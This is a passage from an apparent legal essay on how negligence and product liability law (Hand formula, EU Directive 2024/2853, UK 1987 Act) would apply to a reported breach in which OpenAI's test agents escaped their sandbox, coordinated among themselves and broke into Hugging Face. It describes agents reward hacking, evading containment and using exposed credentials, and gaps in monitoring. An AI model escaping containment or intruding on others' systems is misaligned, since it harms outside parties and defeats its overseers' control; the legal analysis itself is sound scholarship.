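The proposal works well for plain errors in the training data. For example, a contractor preparing data for a tool that looks for tumours in medical scans might wrongly label 2,000 tumours as healthy tissue. Because the developer intended the labels to be right, a patient whose tumour the tool missed could argue that the tool departed from its intended design, and would not have to show how the developer should have caught the contractor's mistake. The patient would still have to show that the bad labels caused the tool to miss the tumour, which may be difficult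 because even a properly trained tool misses some.

The proposal fits OpenAI's prototype less well, because the problem lay in what the training rewarded, and the scorer worked as designed. In its account of the training, OpenAI does not attribute the problem to mislabelled or corrupted data. In the bakery, the fault would be in the recipe, which is a design, rather than in the flour.

Herbosch suggests that courts might go further and treat inadequate training in general as a manufacturing defect. That could cover the prototype, but courts would have to define adequate training. If training is inadequate whenever a model does something its developer forbade, developers will be strictly liable for almost every broken rule, and the distinction between manufacturing and design defects will mostly disappear. Courts could instead call training inadequate only when a sensible developer would have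 trained the model better, but they would then be judging reasonable care again.

A manufacturing defect also requires an intended design to compare the product with. An engineer can compare a cracked bottle with its drawing, but no design specifies the numbers inside a model, so the court would have to compare the model's behaviour with the developer's own rules for it. A developer that wrote strict and detailed rules would be liable more often than a competitor that wrote vague ones, which would give both a reason to promise less. A statute could reduce this problem by setting minimum rules for all developers.

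Herbosch also offers a simpler route, which is to apply the risk-utility test rigorously. If a person could have done the job, the court would ask whether the safer alternative was to use no AI. American judges may find this route easier to accept because it doesn't require reclassifying a recipe as an ingredient.

### Why "strict" liability often depends on reasonable care

Product liability has a reputation for being strict, but in design cases much of the strictness disappears. The alternative design must be reasonable, and the product must be "not reasonably safe" without it. As Herbosch explains, this is close to the way American courts decide whether someone was negligent. He compares it to a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Adapted to a design, the formula asks whether

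B < P × L

where B is the cost of the safer design, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a developer could add a better scorer for $2 million, and this would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The improvement would prevent an expected loss of 0.008 × $500 million, or $4 million. Since that is more than the scorer costs, leaving it out counts against the design. If the scorer cost $10 million, the developer could leave it out, and the victim of an accident would probably recover nothing on this theory.

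The earlier Restatement, from 1965, was stricter on manufacturers because it did not require victims to show that a safer design was available. Victims now often need expert evidence about what the developer could have built. In Herbosch's example, a self-driving car crashes in unusual circumstances, and the victim may have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for them, although there are far too many possible situations to test.

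The consumer expectations test is somewhat stricter, since a carefully designed product can still fall short of what a reasonable consumer expects. But developers influence those expectations through the information and warnings they supply, so a company that warns customers that its agents are unpredictable may lower the standard its product has to meet.

Product liability still differs from negligence in two ways. The court examines the product rather than the people who made it, and a developer can be liable for a manufacturing defect that no precaution would have caught. But when harm comes from the way a developer trained its model, an American claimant should expect to argue about what was reasonable.

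### Whether software is a product in American law

Product liability applies only if the AI system counts as a product. American courts traditionally applied it to tangible things, and sometimes treated software that provides information as a service, like advice from an accountant. Herbosch thinks the argument for calling AI a service is strongest when the developer runs the system itself and charges for the outputs. In that situation there may also be no sale, and the traditional rules apply only to products that someone has sold.

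The travel firm that rents a model never receives a copy. Like many companies, it sends its customers' requests to the AI company's computers. If a court calls this a service, the stranger with the loyalty points will probably have to prove negligence. If the same model came installed in a household robot, the robot would clearly be a product.

Herbosch still expects courts to classify AI agents as products, because they have been generous in interpreting the physical-object requirement. The reasons for product liability also apply to software. The developer creates the risk and earns the profit, and an injured outsider would struggle to trace the fault through a chain of suppliers. But courts have not yet agreed. Legal Theory Blog carries Duffourc's example of an online gambling application that counted as a product in one state but not in another. She wants a uniform method of classification.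 Without one, a victim's rights could depend on which state's law applies, even when the software and the injury are identical.

### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules and expressly defines software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. It treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system after that date, the modified system counts as a new product.

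These rules exempt free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model online for anyone to use would not be liable, but a company that built the model into a product and sold it would be.

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition covers all defects, without dividing them into the three American kinds. Judges must consider what the public at large may expect, taking into account factors such as the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, they must also consider any failure to do so. A company that sold separate software for keeping AI agents within their limits might find it hard to defend a failure of that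 software.

Warnings protect manufacturers less than they do in the United States. Under Recital 31, a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. So a developer could not avoid liability to strangers merely by warning its customers that an agent may misbehave.

Recital 32 comes closest to a rule about AI that acts outside its guardrails. Under it, a company whose product is designed so that it can "develop unexpected behaviour" still has to answer for any damage that results. This largely rules out the defence that nobody programmed the act, and it resembles the rule that keepers of dangerous animals such as tigers are liable for the harm the animals do.

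But a recital only explains the rules that follow it, so it guides judges without creating liability by itself. The corresponding rule, Article 7(2)(c), requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after release as one circumstance among several, and the victim still has to prove a defect. A developer might also argue that the recital covers only products that keep learning, and that its own model stopped learning before it went on sale. That seems a narrow reading, because a model that has stopped learning can still behave unexpectedly on a new task. European courts have not yet decided the point.

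### Help with proof

Outsiders usually can't see how a developer trained or tested its model. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order may require the developer to compile new documents and to present technical material in an understandable form. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets.

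Under Article 10, a court will presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Missing records can also count against a manufacturer if the law required the product to be able to log its operations.

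When an agent breaks an explicit rule, that might be such a malfunction. If a family tells a home assistant to tidy its documents and leave the photographs alone, and the assistant deletes every photograph, a judge may see no need for an expert. The argument is weaker if the family gave no instruction about photographs, or if the assistant deleted them for a plausible reason, such as a shortage of storage. People could then reasonably disagree about whether anything malfunctioned.

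In complicated cases, a court also presumes the defect or its connection with the damage if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and states that the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Under recital 30, a court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as a product that another claimant has already proved defective. Identical copies of a model would seem to qualify, although a developer could object that the copies ran in different setups.

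The family of the infant injured by a rigorously tested household robot would recover nothing in negligence, but these rules could change that. Under the directive, the family could argue that a cleaning robot that injures an infant has obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the robot was safe enough or rely on a defence.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

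The most important defence for AI developers is the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A start-up could not defend itself by saying it had never heard of reward hacking, because researchers described the problem years ago. The novice horse owner is in a better position under the Animals Act, where only actual knowledge counts.

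Much may depend on how the court describes the defect. A developer will describe it narrowly, as a tendency to carry out one peculiar sequence of actions that no test would have revealed, while the claimant will describe it broadly, as a tendency to pursue a high score by forbidden means. The broad description seems closer to how people normally talk about defects. Someone who finds that a car's brakes fail in the rain has found the defect, even if they can't predict the particular crash it will cause.

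When the court measures knowledge also matters. Article 11(1)(e) refers to both the moment the product reached the market and the period when it was within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its model remains in control of it. If researchers discovered a weakness six months after release, the developer might argue that it need only show that nobody could have found the weakness on the day of release. Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which supports the claimant. On that reading, a developer has to keep up with research for as long as it can update the model.

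The infant's family might still lose to this defence. If the best experts cannot find out why the robot failed even after the accident, that is some evidence that nobody could have discovered the defect beforehand. An opaque system could therefore help its manufacturer. But the manufacturer would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and showing that it tested carefully would not be enough.

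The exceptions in Article 11(2) limit the defence that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, and that source was within its control. A developer that hosts its own model can therefore rarely use it. The developer can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because the exceptions do not apply to that separate defence.

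Countries can restrict the development risk defence under Article 18. They may keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, left the defence out when they implemented the 1985 rules. A country may also introduce new restrictions, but only if they apply to specific categories of product, are proportionate and serve a public interest. It must notify the European Commission and normally wait six months, during which the Commission may give a non-binding opinion. One country could therefore remove the defence for AI agents that control machinery while its neighbour kept it. On most other matters within the directive's scope, countries may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive.

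### The British Act of 1987 and its review

Britain still applies the older rules in Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity. The UK Human Rights Blog takes this to exclude software, while Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls the position a legal grey area. A robot with dangerous software is still a physical product, so the infant's family could use the Act. A family whose photographs were on a cloud service would find this much harder.

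The barrister writing for the blog describes both the British and the new European rules as "qualified strict liability", because the test for a defect shares some elements with a negligence claim. The British version of the development risk defence, for example, depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered the defect, which sounds very like a test of reasonable care. The European Commission complained that this wording was too lenient, but the European Court of Justice rejected the complaint in 1997 because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read it more leniently than the directive allowed.

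The Law Commission's terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025), called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals, set out in its summary, *Product liability*, would cover software and AI systems however people receive them. They would also create a rebuttable presumption of defect, add a way of sharing the risk where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, and allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. Existing defences would stay but be adapted for digital products.

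These proposals would bring Britain's rules closer to the EU's, but not soon. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

### What this means for the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face would gain very little from any of these rules. The breach happened in July 2026, too early for the new directive to apply. Even if the same thing happened in Europe in 2027, three features of the case would hinder a claim.

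The prototype was an unreleased model under internal test. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Keeping a model in-house is not a complete defence, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product "for their own use". But putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Hugging Face could argue that testing a model to develop a business is commercial activity. OpenAI could reply that a manufacturer tests a product to find out whether it is fit for service. That reply seems stronger for a prototype than for a model that staff already use every day. If OpenAI had already released the model, it would have been placed on the market, but OpenAI would say that customers never received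 the version it tested with reduced safeguards.

American law creates a similar obstacle, because product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products. If a car company's experimental vehicle left the test track and hit a cyclist, the company would face a claim about how it ran the track, since nobody had bought the vehicle. The comparison suggests that product liability would not cover harm caused while AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before selling them, which is when they may take some of their greatest risks.

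Hugging Face is also a company, and only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, businesses cannot benefit from the British Act either. The European Commission proposed giving victims of AI in general similar help with proving their claims, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Finally, nobody suffered bodily injury. The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for work. Hugging Face's losses were mainly the cost of repairs and the leak of some information. Recital 20 distinguishes a leak from the destruction of data, and recital 24 excludes purely economic losses. American businesses can bring product liability claims, but Herbosch notes that courts consistently refuse to award purely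 economic losses in them.

A private person could have a better claim after a similar breach. If a released AI agent broke into a photographer's account and deleted the only copies of her holiday pictures, she could claim under the directive for the cost of recovering them. She could not if she also used the pictures for work, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. The rule for physical property is broader, so if the same agent wrecked a laptop she used both at home and for work, she could claim for it.

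The defect argument is therefore strongest when a system that a developer has released hurts a person or damages private property. It is much less useful to businesses that deploy AI agents or operate online alongside them.

The British government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin reports that the consultation will build on the Law Commission's review and concern breaches that insecure technology makes possible. This could help a business that suffers an attack, but the defendant might be the company whose insecure software let the AI agent in, rather than the agent's developer.

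## Treating the behaviour as a failure of reasonable care

To sue for negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless and that the carelessness caused a kind of harm the law compensates. It would not have to show that the prototype was defective or that OpenAI had sold it to anyone. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, although most scholars who write about AI would prefer stricter liability.

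Defenders of a negligence standard think that a company which has taken all reasonable care has done nothing wrong, and that bad luck alone is a poor reason to make it pay. They also like that the standard encourages companies to take worthwhile precautions, since doing so lets them avoid liability. Courts already apply the same standard to surgeons, lorry drivers and builders, so they can apply it to a new technology without first deciding what the technology resembles.

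### The four parts of a claim

A claimant must first establish a duty of care. The law ordinarily requires people whose activities create a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care, even towards strangers. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital's computers and switched off a ventilator, few lawyers would doubt that OpenAI owed the patient a duty. Hugging Face has more difficulty establishing a duty, because nobody was hurt and most of its loss was financial.

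The evidence that OpenAI breached its duty of care is much better. On 5 July, after the outage, its security staff found signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the internal service agents used to install software. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and reported the flaw to the software's maker. A court would count this as care. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later without monitoring the agents' reasoning, and the leaders handling the response still had not heard about the message board. Their ignorance is a weak excuse, because a court judges the company as a whole, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

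Hugging Face would then have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring software would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is strong evidence. OpenAI could reply that a page does not stop a test, since its staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A court would probably ask what a careful team would have done after the page, and a defendant usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that it would have carelessly ignored the warning.

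Hugging Face's users also contributed to the harm by mistakenly exposing their credentials on the web, where the agents found and used them. This would not defeat the claim, because an accident can have several causes. If Hugging Face's own security was careless, the court would reduce the company's damages award, though it is hard to call a company careless for having a flaw that nobody had discovered.

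The last part is the scope of liability. A careless defendant pays only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, which is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child instead drops the gun on her foot and breaks a toe, the hunter does not have to pay, because the risk of dropping a heavy object is not what made handing over the gun careless.

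### What the Hand formula would ask

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and somebody on board could have called for help in time. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant there. He used the formula B < P × L, which courts now adapt to product designs. Under it, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the expected loss it would prevent (P × L). That loss includes harm to strangers, so a company that counts only its own exposure will take too little care.

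Suppose, with invented figures, that a hacking test has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a break-in that costs outsiders $50 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Better containment would cost $300,000 and lower the chance to 0.2 per cent, which prevents an expected loss of $900,000, so the company should pay for it. Monitoring would cost another $100,000 and stop four out of five of the remaining break-ins. If the containment works as planned, monitoring would prevent only $80,000 of the remaining $100,000 expected loss, so a careful company could leave it out.

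The answer changes if agents get through the containment. Suppose the company repairs it but can no longer be confident that the chance of a break-in is below 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000, and monitoring would prevent $400,000 of it for the same $100,000. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it decided to resume testing. Relying on isolation may have been reasonable in April, but was much harder to justify after agents had taken over an internal service.

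Changing permissions often takes less work than changing containment or monitoring. Many of OpenAI's research tasks shared one credential for installing software, and OpenAI removed it from new work only after the outage. Separate, narrower credentials would have taken some engineering time and been less convenient. A court would ask how much they would have reduced the risk. The reduction might have been small, since the agents later got out through a different flaw.

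The burden of a precaution includes any benefit the public loses because of it. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so cancelling them would hurt the public as well as OpenAI. That helps to justify switching off the safeguards that would have stopped the models from attempting the exercises, but it does little to justify the lack of monitoring, because software can alert staff without interfering with what the test measures.

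Nobody can give a precise probability of an accident for a model that has never run before, and American juries rarely do the arithmetic in the Hand formula. English judges weigh much the same considerations without a formula. The formula is mainly useful for making each side name a specific precaution and say what it would have achieved.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

OpenAI attributes the breach to an "outlier scenario" in which several rare things happened together: impossible exercises, unusually persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. Few victims of AI systems would win if a defendant had to foresee all of that, but the law requires much less, as two well-known cases show.

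In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Hot metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which lit the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but in 1961 the Privy Council held that fouling was a different kind of damage and that they did not have to pay for the fire.

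Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords considered an open manhole in Edinburgh that Post Office workers had left unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy was exploring it when a lamp fell in. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell into the hole and was badly burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the boy won because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might be burned. The court required the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it came about.

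Nobody has a fixed method for deciding what counts as a kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt and burn another worker. The Court of Appeal could have held, as in *Hughes*, that burns were foreseeable. Instead, it held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, so the injured worker lost.

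In *Jolley v Sutton*, the outcome depended on how broadly the court described the foreseeable risk. A council left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children might climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and the injured boy won.

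The same choice would probably decide a claim about the Hugging Face breach. A narrow description would require OpenAI to have foreseen that supposedly separate agents would organise themselves on an improvised message board and attack a particular company for information that turned out to be useless, which was close to unforeseeable. A broader one would require it to have foreseen that agents set to break into software might break into a computer outside the test. OpenAI built a sandbox because it had thought of something very like that. If the description is only that AI might cause some harm, every accident is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement doesn't rule out any claim.

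The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights points out that claimants can increasingly cite recognised categories of risk, such as misuse and overreliance, to show that the general type of harm was foreseeable. Some of those categories are so broad that a court should require more. A sensible way to choose the level of description is to ask what the precaution the defendant left out was meant to prevent. A barrier between hacking agents and the internet is meant to keep them out of other people's computers, whatever their route or goal. The middle description fits that purpose. It would not cover a Hugging Face engineer who crashed her car while driving to work at midnight to deal with the intrusion, because isolating a sandbox is not meant to prevent car crashes.

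Foreseeability also depends on the evidence in each case. The owners of two ships that burned in the same Sydney fire brought their own claim, and this time the judge found that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. In 1966 the Privy Council held the defendants liable because stopping the spill would have cost nothing, and a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage without a good reason. An AI developer could likewise win one case and lose the next if the later claimant had better evidence of what the company knew.

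### Ramakrishnan's qualified defence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the liability standard for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. The same model can write poetry, operate a browser and search software for security flaws, and its developer may sell it, publish it or use it only in-house. Rules made for products or dangerous activities cover only some of these cases, while a duty of reasonable care can cover all of them, including those where a developer lets thieves steal a model or carelessly entrusts a dangerous one to somebody who should not have it. Ramakrishnan mentions the Hugging Face breach as the first known case in which a misaligned model used inside a frontier company escaped and caused trouble outside it.

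His other main argument concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. A model that finds security flaws helps a hospital repair its software, which benefits thousands of patients who pay the developer nothing. The same model might also help a criminal. If the developer must pay for every harm but collects only a fraction of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can count the patients' benefit when deciding whether the release was reasonable. This argument is persuasive for released models with many uses, but less so for the July test, because OpenAI could have learned what it wanted to know while watching the agents more closely.

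Ramakrishnan concedes that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find. This is understandable in OpenAI's case, because most of the evidence against the company comes from its own report. A developer that deliberately avoids looking for dangers is still careless if a reasonable company would have looked, but an outsider will struggle to prove what a search would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that the public also needs regulators or independent experts with the power to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

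### Abungu's rule for injuries by AI agents

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, concentrates on the defence that nobody could have predicted what an AI agent did. He imagines an agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, so that the patient dies. In another example, an agent that runs a house turns on the stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Each developer would say the particular sequence of events was too strange to foresee.

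He proposes a rule with three parts:

1. Where the law on foreseeability already favours injured people, courts should leave it alone.
2. When deciding whether a developer owed a duty, courts should stop examining the details of the accident. They should accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.
3. When deciding breach and proximate cause (the American term for the scope of liability), courts should go on examining the facts of each case.

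The second part matters because judges usually decide whether a duty exists, and can dismiss a case for lack of one before a jury hears it. Juries usually decide the other two questions. Under Abungu's rule, the heart patient's family would avoid that dismissal and could argue about what the developer should have done.

Herbosch also thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable, and Gabriel Weil would have judges take a similarly broad view when deciding proximate cause. Abungu argues that developers in particular should bear the burden because their "abstraction choices" make a model opaque and unpredictable. In his view, they preferred performance and independence to behaviour that people can understand, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting surprises as a defence.

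That reason is only partly convincing. A developer can choose how much freedom to give an agent, but nobody yet knows how to build a fully understandable model that is as capable as the best ones, so the choice is often whether to build such a capable model at all. Someone who thinks that choice is enough to make a developer responsible for the model's unexpected behaviour has a reason to favour strict liability, but Abungu does not go that far.

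He concedes several limits to the rule, which covers only personal injury caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight, and only under American law. It would change the outcome mainly in states where judges still rely heavily on foreseeability to decide whether there was a duty. It would not cover truly outlandish harms, and a developer could still persuade a jury to describe the harm as narrowly as the court did in *Doughty*. The rule would not help Hugging Face, which suffered no personal injury.

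### Proving what went wrong

Outsiders rarely know how a developer trained, tested or supervised its model. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that even AI companies often claim they cannot tell how a system reached a harmful decision. Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack on its own systems, largely using AI, but it could not tell from its records what OpenAI's staff had known in June. Even METR's investigators, whom OpenAI had invited in, could not read most of the agents' messages themselves in the six days they had.

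Negligence concerns what people did, so Hugging Face has to prove that staff received certain warnings, restarted the tests and left the monitoring off, but it does not have to explain why an agent attacked it. To get evidence, an American claimant can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The model's opacity is a greater obstacle if the alleged carelessness was in the training, because the claimant must then show that better training would have changed the model's behaviour.

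Ramakrishnan expects that people injured by shocking behaviour, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the expense of finding it, and the uncertainty, may lead them to accept a low settlement or not to sue. He would therefore let the behaviour itself count as evidence of carelessness. Courts already do this for some accidents. When a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by in Liverpool in the 1860s, the court held that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and left the warehouse owner to explain the accident.

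Ramakrishnan calls his version a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" and suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the act would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's own specific intentions. He would also count intentions that a developer would be careless not to have, so that developers don't benefit from having none. The Hugging Face breach qualifies easily, since OpenAI itself calls the actions unintended and a person who did the same would probably have committed a crime.

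In the milder form of the proposal, a jury could find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness, but would not have to. In the stronger form, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The stronger form would help more victims, but a developer might be unable to prove this if nobody understood why its model misbehaved, which would in effect make it strictly liable.

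### The missing standard of care

Reasonable care is harder to judge in frontier AI development than in surgery, where a court can ask other surgeons how a careful one behaves. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, their methods change every few months, and they keep many of those methods secret. A developer may say that it did what its competitors did, and a victim may have no way of showing that all of them should have done better.

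Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but courts make the final decision. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. Working radios would have picked up the weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

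A court can also judge a company against its own practice. Before the breach, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but concentrated less on research tests. Hugging Face could ask why agents trained to break into computers were supervised less than agents that wrote software. It could not simply point to the monitoring OpenAI added afterwards, because American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. They may admit such evidence if the defendant claims the precaution was not feasible.

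More formal standards are beginning to appear. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and a court could compare a developer's conduct with its own framework. Ramakrishnan also mentions proposals by Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi for a professional standard like the one for doctors. That would give judges a clearer standard to apply, but it would be risky if it left a few competing companies to define good practice for themselves. Until better standards exist, courts may well decide similar cases differently, and a company that wants to be careful will not always know what the law requires.

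### Risks that remain after reasonable care

Hawthorne's doubt about negligence is that outsiders may still be in danger when companies take reasonable care. This follows directly from the Hand formula. In the example above, a company with good containment could leave out the monitoring, and each test would still carry an expected loss of $100,000. Across the industry, a hundred such tests would carry an expected loss to outsiders of $10 million, and the companies would owe nothing because they had taken reasonable care.

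Defenders of the reasonable-care standard reply that people already accept the same rule elsewhere. Careful drivers injure pedestrians every year, and the pedestrians or their insurers bear the cost unless somebody was at fault. Making people pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid might discourage worthwhile activities.

The reply works best for small risks that people impose on each other, and the risk from OpenAI's tests was not of that kind. An accident that a large developer would hardly notice could also ruin a small company. Negligence law also gives a developer little reason to consider whether fifty tests would do instead of a hundred, because courts usually examine how carefully a company did something and seldom how often. Hawthorne's doubt therefore matters most for activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. It matters less for the July breach, because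 there is good evidence that more care would have helped.

### Purely financial loss

Even a claimant with overwhelming evidence of carelessness may lose if the harm was only financial. The usual English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), in which workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a factory while it was melting metal. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that batch. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit it lost on four more batches it could not melt while the power was off, because no damage to its property had caused that loss.

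American courts have similar rules, with exceptions that vary by state. When gas leaked for months from a storage site near Los Angeles, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. If an attack closed Hugging Face for a week, every company that relied on its models might ask for compensation.

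Hugging Face could try to argue that some of its own loss was physical damage, because its machines still worked but it could not trust them until it had rebuilt them. A 1998 case offers some support. The English Court of Appeal treated land as damaged because radioactive material had mixed with the soil and somebody had to pay to remove it. A judge might accept the comparison for the rebuilt machines, but probably not for the leaked data. The worry about unlimited claims is also weak here, since Hugging Face was the main target and its repair costs are a definite sum. That is a good reason to change the rule, but a trial judge may not feel free to do so.

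Ramakrishnan accepts that this is a serious gap, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer loses only money, so the developer generally owes no duty in negligence. The customer also cannot sue the agent for fraud, because it is not a person. A human who committed the same fraud would be liable.

He proposes extending the duty of care by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional torts. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things the law forbids people to do. Breaking into computers is one of those things, so the duty would help companies in Hugging Face's position if courts also applied it to models used in-house. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness, and the list of forbidden acts would limit the number of claims. For example, a shop that lost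 trade because an agent gave a customer poor advice would still recover nothing.

A statute can avoid the problem. On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's computer-crime law. That law lets a computer's owner recover compensation from an intruder, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. But the defendant must have acted knowingly, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

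## The view that the owner should be excused when the AI acted on its own

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody there learned of the attack until days after it ended. This gives OpenAI an obvious defence, which is partly why the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Some people think an owner in that position should owe nothing. One of their arguments, about fairness, leads to much the same results as negligence law. Another, about causation, goes further and would excuse even a careless owner.

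### Harm that the owner neither intended nor foresaw

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Writing about Tay, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone sets out the argument that it is unfair to blame someone for what they neither intended nor could foresee. If Tay had falsely accused a schoolteacher of theft, no Microsoft employee would have written the accusation, wanted it or even heard of the teacher.

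People excuse each other for harm they could not have foreseen. A host whose guest has an allergic reaction to a spice has done nothing wrong if neither of them knew of the allergy. European product law also excuses producers for defects that nobody could have discovered.

The argument requires both that the owner didn't intend the harm and that the owner had no reason to expect it. A drunk driver doesn't intend to hit anyone but still deserves blame, because the danger is obvious. So OpenAI cannot rely only on never having wanted the break-in. Tay is also a debatable example, since a company that lets strangers teach a chatbot in public has some reason to expect what they will teach it. Microsoft apologised for what it called a critical oversight.

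A more serious objection is that a person can owe money without deserving blame. A court can order a tiger's keeper to pay without thinking badly of him. Defenders of the excuse can answer with an argument that Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, made in 1881. He thought the loss from an accident should stay with whoever suffers it unless there is a particular reason to move it, because moving it costs money and does not undo the damage. If OpenAI and Hugging Face were equally innocent, Hugging Face's innocence would not be a reason to make OpenAI pay.

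This is probably the best explanation of why the loss might stay with Hugging Face. But even if OpenAI had taken every precaution, it would still have chosen to run the test and hoped to learn from it, while Hugging Face would have had no say. Someone who thinks that choosing a risk and gaining from it are reasons to pay will not accept the excuse, however unforeseeable the harm was.

### Whether the AI's act breaks the chain of causation

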